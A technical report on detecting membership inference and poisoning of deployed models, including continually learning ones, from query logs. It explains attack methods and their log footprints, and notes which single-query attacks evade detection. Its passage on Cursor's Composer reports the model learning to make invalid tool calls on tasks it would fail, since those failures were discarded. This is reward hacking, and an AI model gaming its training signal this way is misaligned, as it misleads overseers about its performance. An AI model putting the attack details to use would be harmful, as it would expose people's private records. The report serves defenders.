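# Detecting attacks on deployed AI models from their logs, including poisoning during continual learning

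## Deployed models, their attackers and continual learning

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from patterns in example data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs fit the examples well enough. A deployed model, such as a spam filter or a chatbot, is one that its developers have put into service to answer requests from users or other software. Each input it receives is a query, and an operator can keep a query log that records queries, answers, accounts and times.

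Attackers may query a model to find out what was in its training data or to corrupt what it learns next. The query log is often the only place where the operator could detect these attacks.

Such people rarely need inside access. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST, describes attacks that assume no knowledge of the system as the most practical kind, because they work through the same interface as normal use. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), counts a provider's own customers among the possible attackers, along with anyone else who has access, authorised or not. If a provider hands over the whole model and the customer runs it on their own machines, the provider may never see the queries and so may have no logs of them to analyse.

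### Membership inference

Membership inference means working out from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data. The ICO's example is a model that predicts when a patient will leave hospital. An attacker queries the model with details they already have about a neighbour. If the model returns its prediction with unusually high confidence, the neighbour's record was probably in the training data. The attacker can then infer that, during the collection period, the neighbour visited one of the hospitals that supplied the data, though the attack doesn't reveal any new fields from the record.

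The leak is a side effect of training: models are often slightly more confident about examples they trained on than about new ones. To judge what counts as "unusually high", the attacker needs something to compare with, and gets it from reference models, similar models that the attacker trains or downloads. Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, describe the strongest current attacks as a test between two hypotheses. If $c$ is the confidence that the target model returns for the record, the attacker estimates

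$$\Lambda = \frac{p(c \mid \text{record in the training data})}{p(c \mid \text{record not in the training data})}$$

and a ratio well above 1 points to membership.

The harm from this depends on who is in the training data. If the model learned from a large sample of the general population, knowing that someone is in the data reveals very little about them. Knolle and colleagues contrast this with a model that predicts from routine blood tests whether cancer immunotherapy will work. Its training data came from cancer patients, so proof that someone is in the data reveals their cancer diagnosis.

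The ICO names overfitting as one cause of the weakness. An overfitted model has nearly memorised particular examples and learned less of the general pattern. Avoiding overfitting reduces the weakness but doesn't eliminate it. Knolle and colleagues took explicit steps against overfitting on seven clinical datasets and still found a small group of highly vulnerable patients in each.

### Poisoning

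An attacker poisons a model by adding chosen data or feedback to what it learns from, in order to corrupt it. For example, a spam filter might retrain every night on the messages that users reported as junk or moved out of the junk folder. A spammer could open a few hundred accounts, send advertisements to them, and have each account mark the advertisements as wanted mail. If the filter learns from enough of these false labels overnight, it lets the same advertisements through to everybody the next morning.

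Attackers have tried to poison deployed models that keep learning. Vassilev and colleagues describe several large efforts to mislead Gmail's spam classifier, in which attackers sent millions of emails. At VirusTotal, a service that classifies malware, someone submitted many similar samples of one ransomware family so that the service would misclassify it. Microsoft released its chatbot Tay on Twitter in 2016 and took it down within 24 hours, after users had poisoned it. Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult in the real world because the attacker needs some control over training. In these three cases, attackers had some control because the operators continuously updated their models on whatever data came in.

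Some poisoning lowers a model's overall accuracy, and an operator who tracks accuracy will usually notice. Targeted poisoning changes the model's answers to only a few chosen inputs, so its average accuracy barely changes. A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when an input contains a chosen trigger. In an early demonstration from 2017, researchers added a small patch to some of the training images and changed those images' labels. The resulting classifier gave the attacker's label to any picture with the patch on it. A spam filter with a backdoor could pass every test its operator runs and still let through each message that contains the trigger.

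Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, classify attacks by their direction of flow, from model to data or from data to model. Membership inference is a model-to-data attack that steals information without changing the model, while poisoning changes the model through the data it trains on. An investigator can use the direction to decide where to look. Membership inference leaves traces in the queries and answers, but comparing the model's weights before and after will reveal nothing. Poisoning leaves traces in the inputs and feedback the model trained on, and in the difference between the old and new versions of the model.

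Poisoning and membership inference aren't entirely separate. Wang and Luan cite work in which poisoning made a model considerably more vulnerable to membership inference, so an operator who finds signs of poisoning has some reason to check for membership inference too.

### Models that keep learning

Many deployed models don't learn from use. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes the usual practice as training a language model, releasing it in a fixed form, and discarding the experience it accumulates in deployment. One user's input to such a model can't change the responses that other users get later.

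Developers have good reasons to keep training a model after they deploy it. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, explains why Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, trains its Composer model on live use. Developers can fairly easily simulate a computer for the model to practise on, but simulating the people who direct its work is much harder, and training on real use avoids the errors that simulating them would introduce. *Machine learning principles*, guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), also says that continual learning helps correct wrong predictions and gives attackers a moving target.

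From a security point of view, the NCSC defines continual learning as "any time that your model's behaviour is affected by data collected during operation", and warns that it is not always obvious. The definition is broad enough to include products that their operators may not think of as learning. Four arrangements fall under it, and systems often combine them.

- Immediate online updates. The model adjusts as inputs arrive, as Tay did. Nobody has time to inspect an input before it takes effect.
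- Periodic retraining on logs. The operator gathers a batch of logged data, trains on it, and releases the result as a new version. The nightly spam filter works this way.
- Training on user ratings. The lesson comes from users' verdicts on the answers, which might be a thumbs-up or a complaint in the next message.
- Stored memories. The weights stay fixed, but the system saves notes from earlier tasks and consults them when it answers later ones.

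*Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026), a survey, mainly distinguishes learning within a deployment from learning between deployments, though the two can run at the same time. The distinction is useful to defenders because learning between deployments leaves a gap in which someone can examine the data, although that gap can be short. Jackson and colleagues describe a cycle that takes about five hours. It starts by collecting billions of tokens (fragments of text) from users' interactions with the current version of Composer. Cursor's pipeline turns them into reward signals and recalculates the model's weights. The team then runs a set of tests on the result and releases the new version if the scores hold up.

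Composer clearly fits the NCSC's definition of continual learning, but the NCSC's detailed advice may not fully apply to it. Cursor uses reinforcement learning, or training by reward, which the NCSC states its principles do not specifically cover.

Ratings are hard to use for a different reason. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) uses logged triples of a user's task, the model's answer and the user's next message. That message may imply several changes, each suited to different circumstances, or give no reliable basis for any change. Interpreting it is hard even when users are honest, and a dishonest user can use the same account to supply both the task and the verdict on the answer.

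Stored memories are the easiest form of continual learning to overlook. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) keep their weights frozen and learn through a memory system that receives feedback after each task. The weakest feedback is a single bit that records whether the task ended in the correct state. In a real deployment, a customer who confirms that a problem is solved would supply the same kind of signal. An attacker who can produce false confirmations could therefore influence later answers without changing the model's weights, so comparing the weights before and after would not reveal the attack.

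The NCSC notes that learning on a local system affects only that copy of the model, while an update to a shared model reaches everyone who uses it, so poisoning can spread further through a shared model. The NCSC also advises treating a retrained model as a new one and testing it accordingly, because retraining can change its behaviour or make it fail at things it used to get right. Continual learning also exposes more people to membership inference, because once users' queries become training data, an attacker might test whether a particular user's data was included.

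Models that keep learning must also handle drift, which is change over time in the data a model receives, or in the right answers, that no attacker caused. For a spam filter, the data changes when a new delivery company starts sending parcel notices in an unfamiliar format. The right answers change when a shop's customers tire of a newsletter they used to welcome and start reporting it as junk, even though the newsletter hasn't changed. The filter should learn from both, but a poisoning attempt would look roughly the same in the logs: a burst of unfamiliar messages, or of reports that contradict last month's.

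### How to score a detector

A detector reads the log and flags items that look like part of an attack. Suppose a service receives 100,000 queries in a day, 100 of them belong to an attack, and the detector sorts the queries as follows (the counts are invented).

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack queries | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless queries | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

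The detection rate is the share of attack items that the detector flags, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags, here 999 out of 99,900, or 1%. Precision is the share of flagged items that belong to an attack, here only 90 out of 1,089, or about 8%. An analyst reviewing the day's flags would find about eleven harmless queries for every attack query.

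Precision is low because attacks are rare. If 10,000 of the 100,000 queries had been hostile, the detector, with the same two rates, would have flagged 9,000 of them and 900 harmless ones, for a precision of about 91%. Researchers often test detectors on data where attacks are plentiful, and precision in such a test is a poor guide to precision on a service where they are scarce. To reach 90% precision on the original day at the same detection rate, the detector would need a false positive rate of about 0.01%.

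Most detectors give each item a suspicion score and flag everything above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more innocent users. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the detection rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. The area under the curve, or AUC, equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Because the AUC covers all thresholds, including many that produce more false positives than any operator could accept, a detector with an AUC of 0.95 may still catch very little at a false positive rate of 0.01%.

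Researchers also use the AUC to grade attacks, with members and non-members of the training data in place of hostile and harmless queries, but an average AUC can hide large differences between individuals. For each dataset, Knolle and colleagues trained 200 models on random subsets of the patients. For every record, they compared the models that had trained on it with those that had not, which gave a separate AUC for each patient. The attacks did not do much better than guessing when pooled over all patients, but they were nearly perfect for some. The share of such patients grew with the size of the model. On a set of skin images, no patient had an AUC of 0.95 or more with the smallest network, but about one in ten did with a much larger one.

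### The case for monitoring, and two doubts about it

The NCSC recommends monitoring user activity because many attacks, including membership inference, involve querying a model repeatedly, often much faster than a typical user would. An operator who knows what normal use looks like can flag unusual activity, investigate it, and slow down the accounts responsible. The NCSC offers no universal threshold because the criteria depend on each system's purpose and expected inputs. The ICO gives similar advice and adds that an operator may need to suspend or block an account.

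This reasoning looks sound for an attacker who is testing thousands of records in a hurry, but weaker for one who cares about a single person. The attack that Knolle and colleagues study needs only one query about the target record, and anyone posing as a real user could send it. They also ran a version against two publicly available chest X-ray models, using one downloaded model as a reference. This version compares the target model's answer with its answers on similar records. They used the other records under test for this, which they say would conceal the extra queries in a real attack. The AUCs were a modest 0.61 and 0.65, and the members and non-members came from different collections, so the figures aren't directly comparable with those from the standard test. Still, a single query about one X-ray is neither fast nor repetitive. It is therefore an open question whether attacks on deployed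 models look unusual in a log, and the answer probably depends on whether the attacker is testing records in bulk or targeting one person.

It is also hard to define "usual" traffic. A detector that compares today's traffic with last month's will raise alarms whenever users change their habits. If it updates its baseline from recent traffic, an attacker's queries can become part of the baseline they are compared with. A model that keeps learning adds to the problem because its answers change too. In Cursor's case, a baseline built on those answers may be out of date within hours.

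A strange change in the model's behaviour does not prove that anyone attacked it. Cursor originally discarded training examples in which its Composer model had made an invalid call to a software tool. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those failures were discarded instead of penalised. The cause was Cursor's rule about which logged data to keep, not anything a user had planted. A detector for a continually trained model therefore has to distinguish an attacker's influence from innocent changes in the users, the model and the definition of normal, and it is not clear that it can.

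## What a log records and what it leaves out

A detector can use only what the operator recorded. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper on logging, lists what an AI system's logs usually contain: inputs, outputs, times, calls to software tools, model versions and errors. Such a log holds much of what an analyst needs to look for membership inference. It is less useful for detecting poisoning, because nothing on the list connects a logged input to the model update that used it.

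### What each field is for

The input is the most useful field in a log and usually the most sensitive. In some membership inference attacks, the attacker sends many slightly altered copies of one record. An analyst who has the inputs can see that forty queries are variations on a single patient's record, but without the inputs they look like forty ordinary requests. A backdoor's trigger is also part of an input, so nobody can search for it in a log that omits inputs.

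The operator should log each confidence score exactly as the user saw it, because rounding scores limits what a membership inference attacker can learn from them. The operator should also log the full score, even when the service returns only a label. In a label-only attack, where the attacker sees only the final answer, the queries often cluster where the model is nearly undecided between two answers, and an analyst can't see this without the internal score. Old answers also help detect poisoning, since they show whether the model used to treat the same input differently.

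Account identifiers let an analyst add up what one user did, but they don't help much against a spammer who does very little from each of a few hundred accounts. A shared network address or payment card might connect the accounts. If the log leaves out those fields, the campaign looks like a few hundred unrelated users who like the same advertisement.

Without timestamps in the log, an analyst can't distinguish 5,000 queries sent in ten minutes from the same number spread over a year. Timestamps also matter because an attacker who knows when the nightly batch closes might send false labels just before then, to leave reviewers as little time as possible.

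The model version matters because a user can ask about the same record before and after an update. If the model's confidence jumps, the update's training data may have included that record. In a log without version numbers, the two queries look like a harmless repeat. The date is a poor substitute when a model changes several times a day, as Cursor's Composer can.

An attack can consist entirely of user feedback, as the spammer's does. The operator needs to log each verdict with the query it refers to and the account that gave it, because a running total of approvals would hide the attack.

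Lineage is the record of which logged data went into which update. Without it, an analyst who finds a burst of false labels can't tell whether the model learned from them, because a training pipeline may discard much of what it collects. The appliedAI Institute, which publishes guidance on complying with EU law, suggests giving every dataset a unique identifier and every training process a run ID. A system that learns through stored memories has no training run to identify, so its log would have to record each time the system saves a memory or uses one in an answer.

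Logs don't record what attackers do on their own machines, which is where a membership inference attacker trains reference models and compares scores. Logs also contain little about what the operator's staff did. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that many serious failures come from breakdowns in delegation and human oversight, which ordinary logs don't capture. For example, a log may show that a reviewer approved an update but not whether they looked at the data.

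### Two invented entries

This is what the spam filter might record for one message to one of the spammer's accounts.

```
query_id:       q-48213907
time:           2026-11-12 22:41:07 UTC
account:        a-771204 (opened 2026-11-10)
network:        203.0.113.58
payment:        none (free account)
model_version:  filter-0611
input:          message m-5529 (text stored separately)
fingerprint:    9c41e7d2
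answer:         junk
score:          0.93 (not shown to user)
feedback:       "not junk", 2026-11-12 22:43:51 UTC
```

The feedback arrived almost three minutes after the answer, so a real system would probably write it as a separate record with the same query ID. That night's update might produce the following entry.

```
update_id:      u-0612
started:        2026-11-13 02:00:00 UTC
old_version:    filter-0611
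new_version:    filter-0612
data_used:      41,870 feedback items from the previous 24 hours
data_list:      batch-0612 (query_id of every item used)
excluded:       1,316 items from accounts under 24 hours old
tests:          accuracy 98.7% (old version: 98.7%)
approved_by:    automatic
```

The data list provides the lineage, so an analyst who distrusts query q-48213907 can check whether it is in batch-0612. It is there because the account that sent it was two days old, which was old enough to pass the age rule. Accuracy did not change, but that doesn't rule out targeted poisoning.

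### From raw log to alarm

The first step is parsing, in which software converts the entries to one format, with one time zone and one name for each field, and joins each piece of feedback to its query. Mistakes at this stage are easy to miss. If the parser skips entries it can't read, an attacker's odd-looking inputs may be among them.

The software then converts each input into a form it can compare with other inputs. A feature vector is a list of numbers that describes the input, such as a message's length and how many links it contains. An embedding is a feature vector that a neural network produces, in which similar texts get similar numbers. A fingerprint is a short code computed from the input, which the software can use to check quickly whether the same input has appeared before.

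Next, the detector groups the entries, usually by account and by a window of time, and gives each group a score. The choice of group can decide whether an attack is visible. Suppose the filter junks an advertisement that went to 2,000 accounts, 300 of them the spammer's, and that users normally rescue 2% of junked messages. All 300 of the spammer's accounts rescue it, as do about 34 of the other 1,700. If $n$ is the number of accounts, $p$ the normal rescue rate and $k$ the number of rescues, one simple score is

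$$z = \frac{k - np}{\sqrt{np(1-p)}} = \frac{334 - 40}{6.26} \approx 47$$

The count is therefore 47 standard deviations above what the operator would expect. The same data grouped by account shows almost nothing, because each account rescued only one message.

The last step is to compare the score with a threshold. Users don't act independently, so a score of 47 isn't the overwhelming evidence of an attack that it would otherwise be. When a filter wrongly marks a popular newsletter as spam, hundreds of subscribers may move it back to their inboxes the same morning. The operator therefore has to set the threshold from past scores on harmless messages, and a person may still need to review the messages that score above it.

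*Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, Sotiropoulos's companion to the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), gives a similar example. A fraud detector triggers an alert when it flags unusually many transactions in a short period, and a reviewer then investigates whether the cause is a change in the inputs, drift or an attacker.

An operator can run these steps in real time or on stored logs. A real-time check can block a query before the model answers, or hold back a piece of feedback so that the next update skips it. But it has to run quickly, often on a short window, and can't use anything that happens later. A search of stored logs can take hours and cover months. If an operator learns in December that a certain phrase is a backdoor trigger, they can search September's feedback for it. The UK government's code warns that developers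 who train on public data will probably discover poisoned data only after training, if at all.

A late log search can't undo an answer that helped someone infer membership, though it may show whose records the attacker tested. Against poisoning, a search helps most if it finishes before the next update. With Composer's five-hour update cycle, a daily search could come four updates too late.

### Privacy and retention

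A log of queries to a medical model is a second collection of patient records, and it includes people who were never in the training data. Sotiropoulos advises chatbot operators to log details like timestamps, session IDs and response times, and to avoid logging full prompts or responses unless they are anonymised or explicitly necessary for troubleshooting. This is reasonable for privacy, but without the prompts an analyst can't see that a user sent forty variations on one record. The analyst could still notice a user who sends queries unusually fast.

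Slow attacks are harder to detect when logs are deleted after a fixed period. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, according to its developer documentation. These logs may contain prompts, responses and the outputs of automated classifiers. OpenAI can keep them longer if the law requires it or if it needs them to protect its services or other people from harm. With a 30-day limit, an attacker who sends one query every five weeks never has two queries in the log at once. Deletion also weakens lineage records, because the list of log entries used in an old update may point to entries that no longer exist.

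Some customers buy access to a model on terms that stop the provider from storing their prompts. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promises eligible customers that it won't keep their prompts or the model's responses after processing a request. Microsoft offers modified monitoring to customers who don't want to let it store their prompts and have people review them, or have no right to. These arrangements rule out an ordinary stateful detector, which judges each query against earlier ones. OpenAI acknowledges that some serious risks may become visible only across several interactions, but its existing safety systems for these customers evaluate each interaction individually.

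Anthropic requires business customers who want its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to let it keep their data for 30 days, as Axios reported in *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). OpenAI is instead testing a system called Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns of misuse across related interactions and sends the company only a narrowly defined safety signal. It isn't clear that such a signal would reveal membership inference, which can consist of individually harmless questions.

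Zero retention probably hinders a defender more in detecting membership inference than in detecting poisoning. OpenAI says it doesn't train on enterprise customers' data unless they opt in, and a prompt that the company neither keeps nor trains on can't poison the next update.

As a compromise, the operator can store a fingerprint of each input and delete the input itself. A cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256 turns any input into a code of fixed length, and identical inputs give the same code. The operator can therefore still count exact repeats and notice when many accounts send the same thing. But changing one character gives an unrelated code, so an attacker can avoid a match by varying each record slightly. Other fingerprints give similar codes to similar inputs, which preserves more of the evidence but also reveals more about the inputs.

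Hashing doesn't make a log anonymous, because someone who has the hashes can guess inputs, hash them and look for matches. If each record consists of a birth date within the last century, a sex and one of 1,000 diagnoses, there are about 73 million possible records, and an ordinary computer can hash them all in minutes. Adding a secret key to the hash prevents this unless the person guessing has the key. The UK code notes that organisations may have data protection obligations even for pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names.

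Aggregated summaries, such as the number of queries per account per hour, are safer still, but they preserve surges in volume and lose almost everything else. An attack that needs only one query does not stand out in the count, and nobody can later run a better detector over the original inputs.

### Stolen and altered logs

A log is itself worth attacking. A thief who copies it gets the users' data and can learn which queries the operator has flagged. An attacker who can edit it can delete their own traces and, if the operator trains on the log, poison the model without sending any queries.

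Sotiropoulos recommends encrypting logs both in storage and in transit, and restricting who can read them. Encryption doesn't stop an insider with permission to write, so some systems also chain their entries together. If $e_i$ is the $i$-th entry and $H$ is a hash function, the system stores

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, e_i)$$

where $\|$ means joining the two pieces of data. Changing an old entry changes its hash and every hash after it. The operator needs to keep recent hashes somewhere else, or the intruder can simply recalculate the chain. Even then, the chain shows only that nobody changed an entry after the system wrote it. A spammer's false label is a perfectly genuine log entry.

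### What official texts require

The UK code is voluntary and distinguishes requirements ("shall") from recommendations ("should"). Operators *shall* log system and user actions, and *should* analyse those logs for anomalies and unexpected behaviour, including behaviour due to drift or poisoning. An operator who stored every log and never analysed any would therefore still meet the requirement. Membership inference appears in the provision on threat modelling but not in those on monitoring.

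The code is firmer about the data a model learns from. It requires developers and operators to check and sanitise data and inputs, and to do so again when they revise a model in response to user feedback or continuous learning. ETSI (2025), a European standards body, turned the code into a standard, EN 304 223, in December 2025. The standard still requires logging ("shall") but only recommends analysing the logs ("should").

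The EU AI Act is binding law, but the articles that matter here cover only high-risk systems. These include AI for certain listed uses, such as remote biometric identification, and AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. A model that guides cancer treatment might well qualify, but a spam filter almost certainly would not.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. It covers events relevant to identifying risks or substantial modifications, and to monitoring the system in use. The article doesn't mention attacks, and the appliedAI Institute notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record.

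Remote biometric identification is an exception because it has a minimum list of fields to log. The list includes the input data only for searches that led to a match. If someone submitted hundreds of faces to find out who was on a watchlist, a log with only the minimum fields would omit every face that didn't match.

*Article 19*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, separately requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26 sets the same minimum for organisations that use the systems.

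As worded in April 2026 on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, Article 15 requires security measures to include, "where appropriate", ways to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and confidentiality attacks. Membership inference presumably counts as a confidentiality attack, though the article doesn't name it. The article also doesn't require detection to use logs, so a log could satisfy Article 12 and still lack the detail needed to reveal poisoning or membership inference.

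Article 15 also has a clause on feedback loops in systems that keep learning, where a model's biased outputs influence its later inputs. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) treats feedback loops as a source of natural shifts in the data. A spammer's false labels would fall under the provision on poisoning instead.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation of 8 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products, according to its text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. A system already on the market by then gets a grace period for as long as its design doesn't change significantly. It is unclear whether routine retraining would count. Older copies of the Act are still online, so anyone relying on exact wording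 will need a current one, such as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which marks every addition and deletion.

Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. Companies that follow the EU's harmonised standards are presumed to comply with the Act, but by October 2026 only one such standard had appeared, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline. An international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft by June, according to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026).

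The European counterpart, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, is at an earlier stage, with a draft from May 2026. The draft lists changes in security status and in measures of data integrity among the events that a log can record. Records of these changes would help an analyst look for poisoning. Where harm is irreversible, the draft would require operators to keep logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. With membership inference, a patient whose diagnosis leaks may not find out for years, so operators could have to keep logs that long.

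## The traces membership inference leaves in a query log

How visible a membership inference attack is in a query log depends mainly on how many queries the attacker needs for each target record. Published attacks need from one to about 10,000, depending mostly on how much the service reveals in its answers.

### Attacks that read confidence scores

An attacker who can see confidence scores needs very few queries. The main benchmark for such attacks, according to *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026), is the Likelihood Ratio Attack, or LiRA. The attacker first trains a set of reference models, also known as shadow models. Some of them train on the target record and others don't. For each model, the attacker takes the confidence $p$ that it gives to the record's correct answer and rescales it as

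$$\phi = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Raw confidences bunch up just below 1, and the rescaling spreads them out so that they roughly follow a bell curve. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) sets out the remaining steps. The attacker fits one normal distribution to the scores from models that trained on the record, and another to the scores from models that didn't. They then send the record to the target model, rescale the confidence it returns to get $\phi_{\text{obs}}$, and calculate

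$$\Lambda = \frac{\mathcal{N}(\phi_{\text{obs}};\, \mu_{\text{in}}, \sigma_{\text{in}}^2)}{\mathcal{N}(\phi_{\text{obs}};\, \mu_{\text{out}}, \sigma_{\text{out}}^2)}$$

where each $\mathcal{N}$ is the height of a bell curve at the observed score.

Suppose the target is a patient's record (the numbers are invented). The shadow models that never saw the record have a mean score of 1.4, which is a confidence of about 80%. Those that trained on it have a mean of 3.4, or about 97%. Both sets have a standard deviation of 0.8. The target model returns a confidence of 96.1%, so $\phi_{\text{obs}} = 3.2$ and

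$$\Lambda = \exp\left(\frac{(3.2-1.4)^2 - (3.2-3.4)^2}{2 \times 0.8^2}\right) = e^{2.5} \approx 12$$

The score is about 12 times as likely if the record was in the training data as if it wasn't. An attacker who initially put the chance that it was at 10% would now put it at about 58%.

For another patient, the same 96.1% could be no evidence that the record was in the training data. If the case is so typical that every shadow model returns about 96%, whether or not it was trained on the record, the ratio is close to 1. So an operator also can't find the attack by searching the log for high scores.

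Training new shadow models for every target takes a lot of compute. Offline LiRA needs less because it uses only models that never saw the record. It estimates how often they would produce a score at least as high as the observed one. In the example, this is about 1.2% of the time, so an attacker who tolerates a 1% false positive rate would narrowly decide against membership.

Attackers do nearly all the work of membership inference on their own machines, so the target model's log may contain only a single entry, with a genuine record and an unremarkable answer. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer, 2026) examined 13 influential attacks on classifiers (models that sort inputs into categories). It reports that LiRA needs 32 to 256 shadow models, but that nine of the 13 attacks need only one query per target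 record.

Some score-based attacks leave more queries in the log. Image models often train on mirrored and shifted copies of each picture, so a LiRA attacker can get a clearer signal by querying such copies too. Jebreel and colleagues put the total at under 100 queries per target.

Other attackers use the target model for calibration. One of the nine single-query attacks also sends about 1,000 random inputs to learn what a normal score is. Another sends a whole dataset of records that were not in the training data. An analyst might notice the volume, but the inputs needn't resemble one another, and the attacker can reuse the results to test any number of records.

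### Attacks that see only the label

If the operator hides the scores, the attacker has to estimate the model's confidence some other way. It usually takes a larger change to the input to change a model's answer on a record it trained on. In a typical label-only attack, the attacker alters the record in many small ways and watches for the label to change. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2020) did this on non-image data by adding random noise to numerical fields and flipping yes-or-no fields. With 10,000 queries, the results were within four percentage points of those from score-based attacks.

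*OSLO* (Peng, Maji and colleagues, 2024) compared several label-only attacks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. One attack tried a few standard alterations, such as shifting the picture, and used about 10 queries per target. Another added random noise and used about 700. Two others searched for the decision boundary, the point where the label changes, and used about 6,000 each. The attacks that used more queries were at most slightly more precise. The best precision was 69% for the 10-query attack and between 61% and 71% for the others.

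Thousands of near-copies of one photograph are easy to spot in a log that keeps inputs, and stateful detectors such as PrivMon look for this kind of pattern. Hiding confidence scores therefore makes membership inference easier to detect as well as harder to carry out, because it pushes most attackers from a method that needs one ordinary query to one that needs hundreds or thousands of similar queries.

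Peng and colleagues' own attack, OSLO (One-Shot Label-Only), is an exception. The attacker trains surrogate models, which serve as shadow models, and uses them to distort a picture just enough that the target model should misclassify it if it wasn't in the training data, but still classify it correctly if it was. The attacker then sends the distorted picture once, and a correct label suggests membership. At its most cautious setting, the attack reached 96% precision but may identify only a little over 1% of members. It also requires a lot of data. For CIFAR-10, the surrogate models trained on as many pictures as the target model, all from the same source.

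Membership inference on text leaves a different pattern. An attacker who can't see a language model's token probabilities can estimate them from the words the model outputs. *Towards Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2025) describes an attack that needs $n$ queries for a text of $n$ tokens, because only the first token of each answer is useful. A 300-token letter would appear in the log as 300 prompts, each one token longer than the last, with almost no output requested. The attacker can save queries by testing only the last part of the text, but this usually makes the attack somewhat less accurate.

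### Attacks that rebuild the scores

A related method is to reconstruct the hidden confidence scores and then run an ordinary score-based attack on them. In Rahimian, Orekondy and Fritz (2020), *Sampling Attacks*, the attacker makes $N$ slightly altered copies $x'_1, \dots, x'_N$ of a record $x$ and counts how often the model $f$ gives each label $c$:

$$\hat{p}(c \mid x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[f(x'_j) = c]$$

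The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the label is $c$ and 0 otherwise. If the model gives 93 of 100 copies the same label, the attacker treats it as 93% confident in that label.

Rahimian and colleagues used 100 copies per record. On records of which of 446 places people had visited, the attack's AUC was 0.89, the same as with full access to the scores. On hospital records from Texas, it was 0.63, against 0.64 with the scores. The gap was larger for images. On CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with more categories, the AUC was 0.66, against 0.78 with the scores.

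The copies have to be very similar for this to work. On the location data, the best setting flipped each entry with 1.5% probability, which changes about seven of the 446. Any two copies would differ in about 13 entries, so a fingerprint that preserves similarity would group them easily.

Some operators add random noise to the scores instead of hiding them. Rahimian and colleagues warn that an attacker can average this noise away by sending the same input repeatedly. Exact repeats are the easiest pattern to find, since they would show up even in a log that stores only hashes of the inputs.

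Attackers can also target systems that look up documents before answering, by testing whether a document is in the store the system searches. This leaves a similar log to membership inference, though it isn't strictly the same attack because the model never trained on the documents. In *BudgetLeak* (2025), the attacker repeats a query with different limits on answer length and compares the quality of the answers. The full attack uses 14 limits, from 10 to 270 tokens. A version with two queries still reached an AUC of 0.974, while an earlier attack needed 30 queries to perform at its best. An operator can spot the pattern only if the log records each request's length limit.

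The visibility ratings in the following table apply when the log keeps full inputs and the attacker uses one account. If the attacker spread the queries over many accounts, every pattern would be harder to see.

| Family | Queries per target | Similarity between queries | Visibility in a log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores, unaltered record | 1 | Nothing to compare | Almost none |
| Scores, with altered copies | 2 to about 100 | High | Moderate |
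| Labels, a few standard alterations | About 10 | High | Moderate |
| Labels, added noise or boundary search | About 700 to 10,000 | Very high | High |
| Labels, one distorted record | 1 | Nothing to compare | Low, unless the distortion shows |
| Labels, text | Up to one per token | Very high (each prompt extends the last) | High |
| Repeated sampling | About 100 | Very high | High |
| Document store, varied length limits | 2 to 14 | High or identical | Low to moderate |

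### Why content can't give away a single ordinary query

The first row of the table is a hard limit for any detector. Let $P$ be the probability distribution of normal queries and $Q$ the distribution of attack queries. A detector that examines only the content of a query must flag some set $A$ of possible queries and pass the rest. Its false positive rate is $P(A)$ and its detection rate is $Q(A)$. If the attacker sends one unmodified record from the same distribution as normal traffic, then $Q = P$, and

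$$Q(A) = P(A) \quad \text{for every } A$$

The detection rate therefore equals the false positive rate at every threshold, so the AUC is exactly 0.5. On the invented day with 100 attack queries among 100,000, a detector with a false positive rate of 1% would flag about one attack query and 999 harmless ones. A more sophisticated detector would do no better, and neither would one that also used the model's answers and scores, because the model computes them from the query.

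A detector's detection rate can exceed its false positive rate by at most the total variation distance between $P$ and $Q$, which is the largest gap between $P(A)$ and $Q(A)$ over all possible sets $A$. If that distance is 0.02, a detector with a false positive rate of 0.1% can catch at most 2.1% of attack queries.

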